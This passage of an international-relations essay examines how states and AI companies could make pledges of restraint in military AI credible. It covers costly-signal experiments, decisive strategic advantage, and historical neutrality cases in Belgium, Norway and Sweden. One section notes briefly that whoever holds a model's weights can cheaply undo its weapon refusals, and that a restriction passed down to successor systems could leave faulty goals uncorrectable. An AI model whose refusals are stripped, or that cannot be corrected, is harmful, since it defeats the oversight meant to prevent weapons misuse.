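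The pledger bears reducible costs immediately but can recover some or all of them by doing what it said it would. Quek developed the idea for threats. A state that has built bomb shelters would suffer less in a war, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that the state recovers its costs by showing restraint. For example, an AI company could lodge a large bond with a foreign bank and get it back after ten years unless an agreed panel found that it had supplied a weapons programme. CSET's own example is investment in interpretable AI models. That is a weaker signal of abstention, because a secret competitor would also benefit from understanding its models.

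Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely Country X was to carry out the threat.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
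|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made a threat more credible only when the sender could recover it. Otherwise, the threat was no more credible than a free one, possibly because receivers took the small cost as a sign that the sender was unwilling to bear a larger one. For instalment costs, even the difference in credibility between the free threat and the most expensive one could have been due to chance.

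These results are weak evidence about promises to stay out of military AI, because participants judged threats and the costs were presented only as numbers. The wording also seems to have mattered a good deal. Average ratings of the four threats that cost X nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than the highest cost produced in three of the four experiments. In an earlier study by Quek, participants played a game with real incentives. Those with a stronger motive to stand firm were more likely to sink costs, so the signal carried information, but recipients were equally likely to back down whether or not they saw it.

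A government can also combine its own signals with those of its suppliers. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* calls the pairing of public and private messages a potentially powerful source of costly signals. If a ministry renounces a weapon and the companies able to build it publicly refuse the work, the government would have to keep many more people quiet to deceive its rivals. But foreign analysts may misread the companies, because firms do not always think about costs as governments do, and some of their actions send unintended signals.

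### When the prize outgrows the penalty

Patell and Guest apply the four mechanisms to an extreme case, in which the United States is the first to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks. It might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way against any rival. The United States could promise not to use that advantage to threaten other states' survival. Unlike a non-participation pledge, this would allow it to go on building AI, but a rival would have the same difficulty believing the promise.

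Part of the difficulty is the "power shift problem". A penalty that looks heavy to a state today may look trivial once that state has become overwhelmingly powerful. Its economy might have grown so much that a large fine would hardly matter, and other countries might no longer be able to punish it. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and break its word.

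Sunk costs can't make a pledge credible when an aggressive state would gain more from being believed than a restrained one. Suppose the rival will start a preventive war unless it sees a signal of restraint, and each side would lose 10 in that war. An aggressive state would gain 50 from dominating the rival later, while a restrained state would gain nothing. The restrained state will give up as much as 10 to send the signal and avoid the war. The aggressive state will give up as much as 60, because peace also lets it dominate the rival. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

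A penalty that falls only on a breach does better. If the penalty exceeds 50, even the aggressive state prefers to keep its promise. Both kinds of state then make the promise, so the rival cannot tell from it which kind it faces, but it can expect either to comply. Reducible costs can work in the same way if the pledger would forfeit enough. But it is hard to find a penalty that large that would still hurt the pledger once it had become dominant.

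Most pledges about military AI concern gains smaller than dominance over another state. A fleet of autonomous drones may be valuable, but it would not free its owner from dependence on trade or allies, so ordinary penalties could still outweigh the gain. But rivals may never discover a secret drone programme, whereas an attempt to dominate another state is very hard to hide. If the chance of exposure is one in five, a penalty of 50 deters only a breach worth less than 10.

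The other difficulty, type shift, arises when the pledger's leaders or their aims change. Suppose a penalty would restrain today's leaders but not more aggressive successors. Let *p* be the chance that such successors take over, *c* the cost to the rival of a preventive war, and *V* the harm it would suffer if the pledger dominated it. The rival does better to fight now if

$$p>\frac{c}{V}.$$

If domination would be ten times as bad as the war, a 10 per cent chance of domination is enough to justify the war. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, but foreign governments may not know that record or may doubt that the restraint will last.

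### Taking away the option

A government could also try to make it impossible to break its pledge, instead of arranging to lose something if it does. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that cannot design devastating weapons, or that can but refuse to, even when their operator asks.

Developers cannot currently make models reliably refuse to design weapons, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo many refusals. A model that does refuse may still make general discoveries that lead to weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction. In principle, developers could make each generation pass the restriction on to the next, but they might then be unable to correct a system with faulty goals, and could make bad principles as permanent as good ones.

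A rival would also need to verify that the United States had given up the option, by checking that every known system was harmless and that there were no unknown ones. This might mean searching the country for secret data centres. Giving up the option removes the temptation to cheat later, but the rival still needs the kind of inspection that was missing when the pledge was hard to believe. Built-in limits on AI chips might help, though Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

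They then describe three mechanisms that they call speculative. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. If the holder returned it after a fixed period, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest permanently placing many AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough. A dominant state might also take them back by force, although it would have to move against the host and its victim at once.

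An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to make up much of the American arsenal, or a rival would worry about the rest. The owner would also have a motive to fool the sensors by faking an attack, and its enemy would have a motive to fool them by concealing one. A geographical limit would be easier to build and agree on, because a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace only has to track its own position.

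Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of the attacker's own assets after a first strike, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked similarly, since a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But sanctions are easier to reverse than the destruction of a data centre, and an enemy would have good reason to forge evidence that would trigger the punishment. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these arrangements today.

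The measures they consider practical in the near term are weaker, and they hope that several together would be enough. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes that use AI, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. The wording would matter, because a 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a one-day attack by machines might not have counted. Some measures could also backfire. If the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons to reassure other countries, those countries might conclude that it knew of a new AI capability and speed up their own work.

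Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that, without any believable signal, militaries and companies will cut more corners on safety for fear that others will overtake or exploit them.

### Why doubt about the threat helps

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if adversaries are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. They think adversaries are more likely to be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to gain it, and whether the United States would use it. The less sure adversaries are, the less the United States has to do to reassure them.

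Suppose a rival assigns a 50 per cent probability to each of these three conditions, given the ones before it. It would then put the overall danger at 12.5 per cent, slightly above the 10 per cent at which it would go to war. If American assurances lowered its estimate for the third condition from 50 to 35 per cent, the danger would fall to just under 9 per cent and the rival would not attack. If the rival were certain of the first two conditions, its estimate for the third would have to fall below 10 per cent. Adversaries may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to hold until they do.

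Doubt about whether the weapon would work has a similar effect in the running example. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance that it would, the expected harm from misplaced trust falls from four times the harm from misplaced distrust to twice that harm, and the threshold drops from 80 to 67 per cent. The costly pledge, which raised the rival's estimate to 79 per cent, would now be enough for the rival to hold back.

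### A record of restraint

A government's reputation can make its promises more credible in two ways. Past restraint is evidence of what it wants, and a good reputation is something it would lose by breaking its word. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that strong states particularly need a good reputation. Their paper is about assurances that a state which gives in to a threat will face no further demands. Strength makes a state's threats more credible, but it also makes these assurances less credible because a powerful state can easily make new demands. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the "assurance dilemma" and uses it to explain why strong states' demands succeed only about a third of the time.

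In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues presented a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans with an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the disputed Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations. Some participants read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. All read that China had reached a territorial deal with Vietnam five years earlier, but some read that China had kept the deal and others that it had since pressed for more. The researchers then asked whether China would still challenge American forces in the region if the United States gave in.

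Participants' confidence in China's assurance, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 1.72 when China had pressed Vietnam for more and 2.06 when it had kept its deal with Vietnam. Chinese military superiority lowered confidence by about 0.2 points. A record of restraint also made participants about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand, without making its threat less believable. Restraint appeared to help a stronger China as much as a weaker one.

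China's treatment of Vietnam had a real but small effect, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's confidence. One past episode is a weak test, and a longer record might have a larger effect. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction as the public, though perhaps not to the same degree.

They also describe how Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, built such a reputation after defeating Austria and France. Bismarck took no Austrian territory and bound Germany with a series of treaties, which helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for decades. Later German leaders undid his work, as one would expect from the type shift problem.

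Vietnam could see whether China kept to the agreed line, and Austria could see that it still had its land. A state that keeps a promise about secret military software builds no such record, because its rivals cannot see that it has done so. They have to judge it by its other conduct, which may be much less reassuring. Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, obtained American assurances against regime change before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against him, which Cebul and colleagues describe as arguably a breach of those assurances.

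## How does perceived political alignment change the judgement?

A rival that cannot see whether a state is keeping its promise also considers whose side that state seems to be on. Perceived political alignment is the rival's view of this, regardless of how the state describes itself. Beijing would probably be more willing to believe Brazil than Australia, an American ally, if each promised not to build autonomous weapons.

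A pledger's perceived alignment with a rival's enemy can lower the rival's confidence in three ways. The rival may think from the start that a friend of its enemy is less likely to be abstaining. It may accept that the pledger is sincere but expect the pledger's own side to force or persuade it to join the race later. It may also interpret whatever the pledger says or does next in the worst light. Much of this is sound reasoning, but an outsider can't easily tell it from prejudice, because both lead the rival to disbelieve the pledge.

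### Starting from a lower estimate

In the running example, the rival put the chance that the other state was abstaining at 30 per cent before it heard any pledge. If that state is an ally of the rival's main enemy, the rival might start at 10 per cent. Out of 100 such states, 9 of the 10 abstainers and 54 of the 90 secret competitors would make the cheap pledge, so hearing it raises the estimate to 9/63, or about 14 per cent. Nine abstainers but only 9 secret competitors would make the costly pledge, so hearing that one raises the estimate to 50 per cent.

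A rival is justified in starting with less trust in a pledge from its enemy's ally if such allies are more likely to arm in secret. They often have reason to, since allies share technology and plan to fight together. But a small ally may sincerely abstain and leave the expensive weapons to its protector, so the rival needs to know how the particular ally behaves.

A rival that starts with a low estimate can still be convinced, but it needs stronger evidence. To move from 10 per cent to the 80 per cent at which it would hold back, it needs evidence that is 36 times as likely to come from an abstainer as from a secret competitor. The costly pledge is only 9 times as likely, which raises the estimate to 50 per cent. A second, independent sacrifice of the same strength would raise it to 90 per cent.

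Officials can get this reasoning wrong by counting the danger twice. The 80 per cent threshold already accounts for the greater harm of misplaced trust. An official who also lowers the estimate to be safe will reject pledges that the government should accept, given its own view of the stakes.

### When a sincere pledger may have to join in

A rival may believe that a pledger is sincere and still doubt that it will be free to keep its pledge. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, treats a state's intentions as the ways it expects to act in a wide range of future situations, and notes that the state may not know how it would act in some of them. An ally that has sincerely promised to stay out of military AI may never have considered what it would do if its protector were losing a war.

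If the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that a sincere pledger would give way in a crisis, it has to multiply its estimate by 0.7.

| What the rival has heard | Rival that starts at 30% | Rival that starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap pledge | 39% | 14% |
| Costly pledge | 79% | 50% |
| Costly pledge, with a 30% chance that a sincere pledger later joins in | 56% | 35% |

Even if the rival were certain that the pledger is sincere now, it would be only 70 per cent confident in the pledge, which is below its threshold. To raise that figure, the pledger would have to show that it could refuse its protector, for example because its treaty leaves it free to stay out of the protector's wars, or because its data centres are out of the protector's reach. A company has a similar problem if its government can legally requisition what it makes.

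The doubt that a state could be pressured into breaking its pledge differs from the fear that new leaders will bring new aims, because the state's aims need not change. The doubt is reasonable as long as the rival can say what form the pressure would take. Otherwise the rival could doubt almost any state's pledge, since almost any state might give in to somebody.

### Reading the pledge itself

Alignment can also change how a rival interprets the pledge. If the rival believes that secret competitors on the enemy's side would make the pledge as often as abstainers would, the pledge leaves its estimate unchanged at 10 per cent.

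It can be fair to distrust a pledge because it comes from a rival's ally. An ally that was arming in secret might be especially keen to pledge, because the rival protecting it would also gain from the deception. The psychologist Charles Osgood thought it irrational that people in the West came to distrust whatever the Soviets praised. The political scientist Robert Jervis replied that anyone who believes the Russians are aggressive is logical to suspect their moves. He wrote that "too little rigidity can be as bad as too much", and compared such people to scientists, who would get nowhere if they gave up a well-supported theory at every odd result.

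This reasoning holds only if the rival applies it to refusals as well as pledges. If abstainers and secret competitors are equally likely to pledge, they are also equally likely to refuse, so a refusal shouldn't change the rival's estimate either. With the original figures, a refusal would lower it from 10 per cent to about 3. A government contradicts itself if it dismisses a pledge as worthless because of who made it but would have treated a refusal as evidence of secret competition.

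### Dulles and the inherent bad faith model

The best-known example of an official who seemed to discount every friendly act is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) analysed his public statements about the Soviet Union. When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker or less successful, but he hardly changed his general judgement that it was a bad state. On this view, conciliation from Moscow was a sign that American pressure was working and should continue. Political scientists call this outlook the inherent bad faith model. Someone who holds it believes that the other side is hostile by nature and explains away any conduct that suggests otherwise.

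*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* traces the same habit through Dulles's statements on the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death in 1953, Soviet disarmament efforts, and brinkmanship, the practice of going to the edge of war to make an opponent back down. An argument is self-sealing if its advocate can reinterpret any objection as further support.

Dulles's explanation was not absurd, since a hostile state that is short of money has good reason to offer a truce. If hostile and friendly states are equally likely to make concessions when they are weak, a weak state's concession is no evidence of which kind it is. But his reasoning is suspicious because he treated friendly acts as evidence of weakness and hostile acts as evidence of hostility, which left the Soviet Union no way to show good faith.

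Public statements are an imperfect guide to what a politician thinks, though, and Jervis points out that leaders may voice fewer doubts than they have. Dulles was also less rigid in office than in his speeches. According to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, he and President Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but not until 1956.

In 1955 Moscow moved towards a treaty on Austria, which Bischof (1992), in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*, calls its first substantial concession to the West in Europe since the war. Eisenhower was sure that the real Soviet target was Germany. Dulles still demanded and got authority to negotiate, and he changed American plans because of the Soviet offer. Bischof thinks Dulles could be much more pragmatic about neutrality than people usually give him credit for.

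### How the public reads reassurance

Experiments show something like Dulles's habit in ordinary people. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, to test whether costly signals reassure everybody or only some people. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to update their beliefs, so the signals drove opinion further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's outlook and dismiss evidence that doesn't. They conclude that a government trying to reassure others needs to know something about its audience's outlook.

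The gap between two rivals' beliefs can widen without bias. In the running example, the costly pledge raises one rival's belief from 30 to 79 per cent and the other's from 10 to 50. The gap grows from 20 to 29 points, although both have followed Bayes' rule exactly. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), describes a sharper test. Two people who start with the same belief, and are equally unsure of it, should respond in the same way to the same costly signal. If they don't, something other than their starting belief is affecting their judgement. A complete lack of movement is also suspicious, because the costly pledge should raise even the more sceptical rival's belief by 40 points.

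Americans also seem to need less evidence of hostility than of goodwill. *Quick on the Draw* reports an experiment in which participants saw mobilising a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. Some of that asymmetry may be prudent, since a government can send withdrawn troops back. It can restart a cancelled software project even more easily, so a government that pledges to stay out of a military AI race should expect at least as much doubt.

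The closest evidence on the United States and China concerns the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to defend itself look to another like preparations for attack. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran a survey experiment in both countries. The results fitted the theory, especially among Chinese participants. Taking the other country's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. Perhaps some of them imagined how threatened the other side felt and concluded that the other side was dangerous. The experiment did not deal with pledges about AI, but it gives some reason to doubt that Americans and Chinese would trust each other's assurances if they understood each other better.

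### Hawks and doves

A rival also considers who is making the promise. Political scientists call leaders who favour confrontation hawks and those who favour compromise doves. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) reviews a large body of research which finds that hawks can more easily persuade their own voters to support peace. If a leader who dislikes compromise recommends an agreement, voters infer that it must be a good one. Foreigners may well suspect the hawk of having a hidden motive.

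Two survey experiments in April and May 2021 tested how 4,575 American adults would react to a conciliatory move by a foreign leader. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2027 in which Russia's president announced that he was closing military bases in the Arctic and hoped to find common ground with the United States. Half read that he had a reputation for favouring military solutions, and half that he had one for favouring diplomacy. The number of bases he closed also varied. In one experiment the United States began with nine Arctic bases and Russia with seven, and in the other these numbers were reversed. The researchers then asked whether the American president should close bases in return.

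| Stronger side in the Arctic at the start | Bases Russia closed | Support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points (possibly chance) |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When Russia closed one base, participants in both experiments were 31 points more likely to think its leader wanted peace if he was described as a dove rather than a hawk. This was a large effect for a few sentences about his reputation. But if Russia was still stronger after closing the base, hardly anyone wanted to close American bases, whether a dove or a hawk led Russia. A defence ministry might likewise find a dove's pledge about AI more sincere without changing its own plans.

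The researchers expected a larger sacrifice to narrow the gap between hawks and doves. Larger sacrifices made Americans more willing to respond in kind, but they did not narrow the gap significantly. Both presidents were fictional, and the experiments took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which has probably made Americans less willing to trust any Russian leader.

Governments negotiating with a rival want a partner who is both sincere and able to deliver. Goldfien argues that they therefore prefer hawks in countries where voters can remove the leader and doves elsewhere. Mikhail Gorbachev could pursue the cooperation he preferred because elections did little to constrain him, while Ronald Reagan's reputation as a hard-liner helped to win American support for what they agreed. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s,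 with Anwar Sadat as the unelected dove and Menachem Begin as the elected hawk. Both cases ended in agreement, so they show how the pairing can work but not how often it fails.

If Goldfien is right, foreigners may trust the intentions of an elected dove who promises to stay out of military AI but doubt that the promise will survive the next election. They would be more suspicious of a hawk's promise, though it might last longer at home.

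### When suspicion is correct

Distrust of the other side is often justified, and the 1930s are the usual example. Robert Vansittart, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, distrusted Germany from the start and read its early moves as signs of hostile intent. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, discounted many of the same moves. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, repeatedly relied on Hitler's private assurances. He and his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, conceded that German aims were extremely hostile only in March 1939, after Germany had broken up what was left of Czechoslovakia.

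Vansittart was right, but that doesn't show that he weighed evidence better. Jervis makes this point about Winston Churchill, who fitted each ambiguous German action into what he already believed, much as Chamberlain did. The same method can fail when the facts are different. Yarhi-Milo found that Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, never revised his view that the Soviet Union was expansionist, whatever sacrifices Gorbachev made. Cyrus Vance, President Carter's secretary of state, held just as firmly to the opposite view and still saw the Soviets as mere opportunists after they invaded Afghanistan.

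The running example suggests how well a government would do by never believing the other side. Among aligned states that make the cheap pledge, 54 out of 63 are secretly competing, so disbelief is correct 86 per cent of the time. Among those that make the costly pledge, it is correct only half the time. The rival should still build the weapon in both cases. But it should sabotage the other state's data centres only if it thinks the chance that the state is keeping its pledge is below 35 per cent, and the costly pledge raises its estimate above that level. A government that never believed pledges would attack anyway.

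### Officials, committees and intelligence services

Most of the experiments tested members of the public, who do not decide whether to credit a foreign promise. Officials have secret information and more practice, which could lead them to judge differently. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. In the Arctic experiments, participants who resembled political elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics mostly reacted like the other participants.

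*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) studied members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that costly signals affected how both they and the public judged a country's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. The politicians differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained those differences better than their military or political experience did. The finding concerns threats, and promises of restraint may work differently, but it gives little reason to expect that experience stops politicians from interpreting signals to suit their existing views.

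Experimental evidence also counts against the idea that a committee of advisers would correct a leader's prejudice. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in which people judged an adversary's resolve either alone or in small groups. Groups began with significantly higher estimates than individuals did, and they changed their minds less in response to new information. If groups treat promises the same way, a pledge will sway a national security council less than it would sway the members individually.

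Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, had earlier run three group experiments on biases that favour hawkish decisions. These included reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. They found that groups were as prone to these biases as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and that more diverse groups did no better. Wayne, who also worked on that study, said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are "a panacea". Jost, Kertzer, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They found that the more hawks dominated the debate, the more likely a confrontational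 decision became, even after allowing for the president's own leanings.

Archives give the best view of how officials judge intentions when the stakes are real. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany and on American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Political leaders rarely agreed on which actions were credible, and their expectations largely determined what they saw. They also gave great weight to personal meetings, including the other leader's mood and tone of voice. Reagan's private conversations with Gorbachev required very little sacrifice from Gorbachev, but they played a critical part in changing Reagan's mind and gave him a context for understanding the actions that required more.

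Intelligence services, by contrast, inferred intentions mainly from military capabilities in their coordinated assessments, because they knew how to count them. Political prejudice could still influence the results. American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions. Analysts of military AI could easily make the same circular argument. If they assume that an unfriendly country's data centres do military work, they will see its growing compute as proof that its pledge is false.

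Jervis suggests that officials decide in advance which events would count against their view of the other side, so that they notice when one occurs. He also suggests that leaders appoint people to argue for unpopular interpretations, preferably people who believe them. In 1962 several ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, which meant that their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought that only an analyst trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice this and realise that the ships were carrying missiles. An analyst assigned to prove that an adversary was keeping its promise might notice different things, such as engineers leaving a weapons laboratory.

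According to his work, people also find it easier to explain away surprising information when it arrives a little at a time, because each piece is small enough to dismiss. A government that backs its pledge by cancelling one programme a year may not change a suspicious rival's opinion, whereas the same cancellations would be much harder to ignore if it announced them all on one day.

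## Which claims of neutrality did rivals disbelieve, and were they right?

Long before military AI, governments promised to stay out of other countries' wars, and their neighbours had to decide whether to believe them. In several cases historians can now check, at least in part, what the neutral country was doing in secret and how much its rival knew. They can also ask whether the rival's doubts influenced what it did next.

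### Disbelief and pretext

A government may say that it disbelieves a neutral because it does, or because it wants an excuse to attack. Motives are hard to prove, but it is sometimes easier to tell from the records whether the government would have acted differently if it had believed the neutral. If it would have done the same thing, its disbelief was a pretext, even if some of the officials who voiced it were sincere.

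This can happen when *G*, the rival's gain from holding back from a sincere pledger, is negative rather than positive as in the earlier examples. An army that needs a neutral's roads or harbours loses by respecting even genuine neutrality. If *L* is 4 and *G* is −1, the usual threshold for holding back, *L*/(*L* + *G*), is 4/3, or 133 per cent. No proof of good faith could satisfy such a rival, because it would attack even if it were certain the neutral was sincere.

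Dates are often the best evidence. A government can't have based a war plan on documents it found after finishing the plan. It also helps to know whether the neutral state offered anything that might have settled the doubt, and how the rival responded.

### Belgium in 1914

In 1839 the great powers, Prussia among them, guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Belgium kept an army and built forts around Antwerp. After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, a total invasion of Belgium seemed less likely than France or Germany crossing its territory to attack the other, according to 1914-1918-online.

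German writers argued during the First World War that Belgium had long since taken sides. Their main evidence was a set of papers that the Germans seized in Brussels after invading. The papers recorded talks in early 1906 between Lieutenant Colonel Barnardiston, the British military attaché, and General Ducarne, the head of the Belgian General Staff. Barnardiston said that Britain had arranged to send about 100,000 troops if Belgium was attacked. Ducarne replied that this could only be welcome militarily, but that it was also a matter for the politicians. The two men then discussed details such as the railway wagons that would fetch the troops from French ports and an interpreter for each company.

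Baron Greindl, who represented Belgium in Berlin, warned his own government that it was unwise to prepare only for a German invasion and unsafe to trust Britain and France to respect Belgian neutrality. Helfferich, in *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, dismissed the defence that the talks covered only a German violation of Belgian neutrality as worth no more than similar statements by British statesmen in Parliament. Fuehr, who also argued the German case, quoted a French war plan in which one army would join the British and Belgians, pass through Belgium and occupy Cologne. He wrote that the German General Staff had other evidence of such cooperation.

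A neutral state that expects an attack from one side has good reason to make contingency plans for help from the other, but the side it fears may see those plans as an alliance.

The dates rule out the captured papers as a reason for the invasion, though. Alfred von Schlieffen, who retired as chief of the German General Staff at the end of 1905, had already planned to attack France through Belgium. On 2 August 1914 Germany demanded passage for its troops, citing an alleged French plan to advance through Belgium, and it invaded when the Belgians refused. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to parliament on the day of the invasion that it broke international law, but a year later he was citing the captured papers to justify it.

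Some German officers probably did believe Belgium would side with their enemies, but even a strictly neutral Belgium would have lain on their route to Paris. When the British government later published Barnardiston's own papers, it became clear that Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, had not known of them when he answered the German charges in 1915. A rival that asked London about the talks might therefore have received a sincere but incomplete answer.

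### Norway in 1940

Norway declared itself neutral when the Second World War began. A neutral has to stop both sides from using its territory, and a government could doubt Norway's ability to do this without doubting its honesty. That ability mattered because German industry depended on iron ore from northern Sweden, much of which went through the Norwegian port of Narvik.

The *Altmark* case seemed to confirm British doubts about Norway's neutrality. In February 1940 this German supply ship was carrying British prisoners to Germany through Norwegian waters. The Norwegians inspected it three times. The third time, they heard the prisoners making noise but would not act without orders from their government. They told the ship to keep out of a restricted zone around Bergen, then let it through in the hope of getting rid of it, according to Naval Gazing's *The Altmark Incident*. On 16 February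 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, sent a destroyer into Norwegian waters to free the prisoners.

People still disagree about who broke the rules first. History of War's *German invasion of Norway, 9 April-9 June 1940* calls the German voyage a blatant breach of Norwegian neutrality, whereas Naval Gazing notes that carrying prisoners through neutral waters wasn't illegal. Either way, both sides had used Norwegian waters, and Norway had stopped neither.

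EBSCO's *Germany Invades Norway* recounts that Hitler then sped up his preparations for an invasion. A special staff had already begun work in January, before the *Altmark* incident, on a plan to reach Norway before the British did. On 12 March the British cabinet decided to land troops at Narvik, then dropped the idea the same day because the war between the Soviet Union and Finland had ended. Britain started mining Norwegian shipping channels on 8 April, when the German invasion force was already at sea. Germany attacked Norway and Denmark the next morning.

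The German government told Denmark and Norway that it had come to protect their neutrality from Allied aggression. German officials called the operation "the military measures for the protection of the neutrality of Denmark and Norway", according to *One Story, Different Voices*, a study of wartime newspapers (Quinlan-Flatter, 2021). Germany was right that Norwegian neutrality might not keep the British out, since Britain had been planning to land there. But its claim to be protecting that neutrality was a pretext, since it occupied Norway for the next five years. Denmark also fell that morning, although neither the *Altmark* nor the mines had anything to do with Danish waters.

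### Sweden in the Cold War

Sweden's declared policy was to join no alliance in peacetime so that it could stay neutral in a war. The policy was only a statement of intent, and in 1956 parliament rejected a proposal to give it a legal basis. In 1959 Prime Minister Tage Erlander told parliament that Sweden could neither prepare for nor discuss military cooperation with members of a great-power alliance if it wanted its policy to remain credible.

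Sweden had already done both. *Had There Been a War* (1994), the report of a government inquiry called the Commission on Neutrality Policy, draws on Swedish and foreign archives and information from more than 200 people. The Commission found that Swedish commanders did not think they could hold out for long against a Soviet attack, so they quietly prepared to receive Western help, mainly American bombing. About thirty officers had wartime orders to go to Western headquarters or to receive foreign officers in Sweden. The armed forces set up radio links with Denmark and Norway that they could connect to NATO's network, and a secure telex line to the US Air Force in West Germany. They also built some runways near the east coast longer than Swedish aircraft needed, most plausibly so that damaged Western bombers could land there. The Commission concluded that Erlander had deliberately given parliament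 a false picture in his statement.

Still, Sweden had not secretly joined the West. The Commission found no joint war plans, no Western guarantee and no obligation to fight. It judged that the preparations complied with international law and left Sweden free to stay out of a war if nobody attacked it. Probably only a very small group of senior officers knew about all the preparations.

How much Moscow knew is harder to establish. The Commission thought Moscow "in all likelihood" suspected cooperation, but it found nothing useful in the Soviet foreign ministry files it examined and had no access to the archives of the president or the security ministry.

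The Soviet Union had a well-placed spy in Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force colonel. SCEEUS's *Russian Information Influence Operations Towards Sweden* states that Sweden had a secret security agreement with the United States and that the KGB knew of it through Wennerström. This goes further than the Commission, which had two retired officers study previously classified parts of the Wennerström investigation and found them of limited interest. But the Commission did not examine intelligence cooperation in detail, so an intelligence agreement would not contradict its findings. The Local's *Cold War treaty confirms Sweden was not neutral* (2013) later covered a Swedish television report on Sweden's long cooperation with the United States and other Western states.

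Moscow may also have cared less about Swedish secrets than one might expect. CIA's *Notes on Wennerstrom Case* recounts, in Wennerström's own words, that he supplied a map showing a secret airfield and a Soviet general tore it up, telling him that the most important task was to learn how NATO planned to fight. The general may have been trying to ease a useful agent's conscience, so this is weak evidence of what Soviet intelligence wanted.

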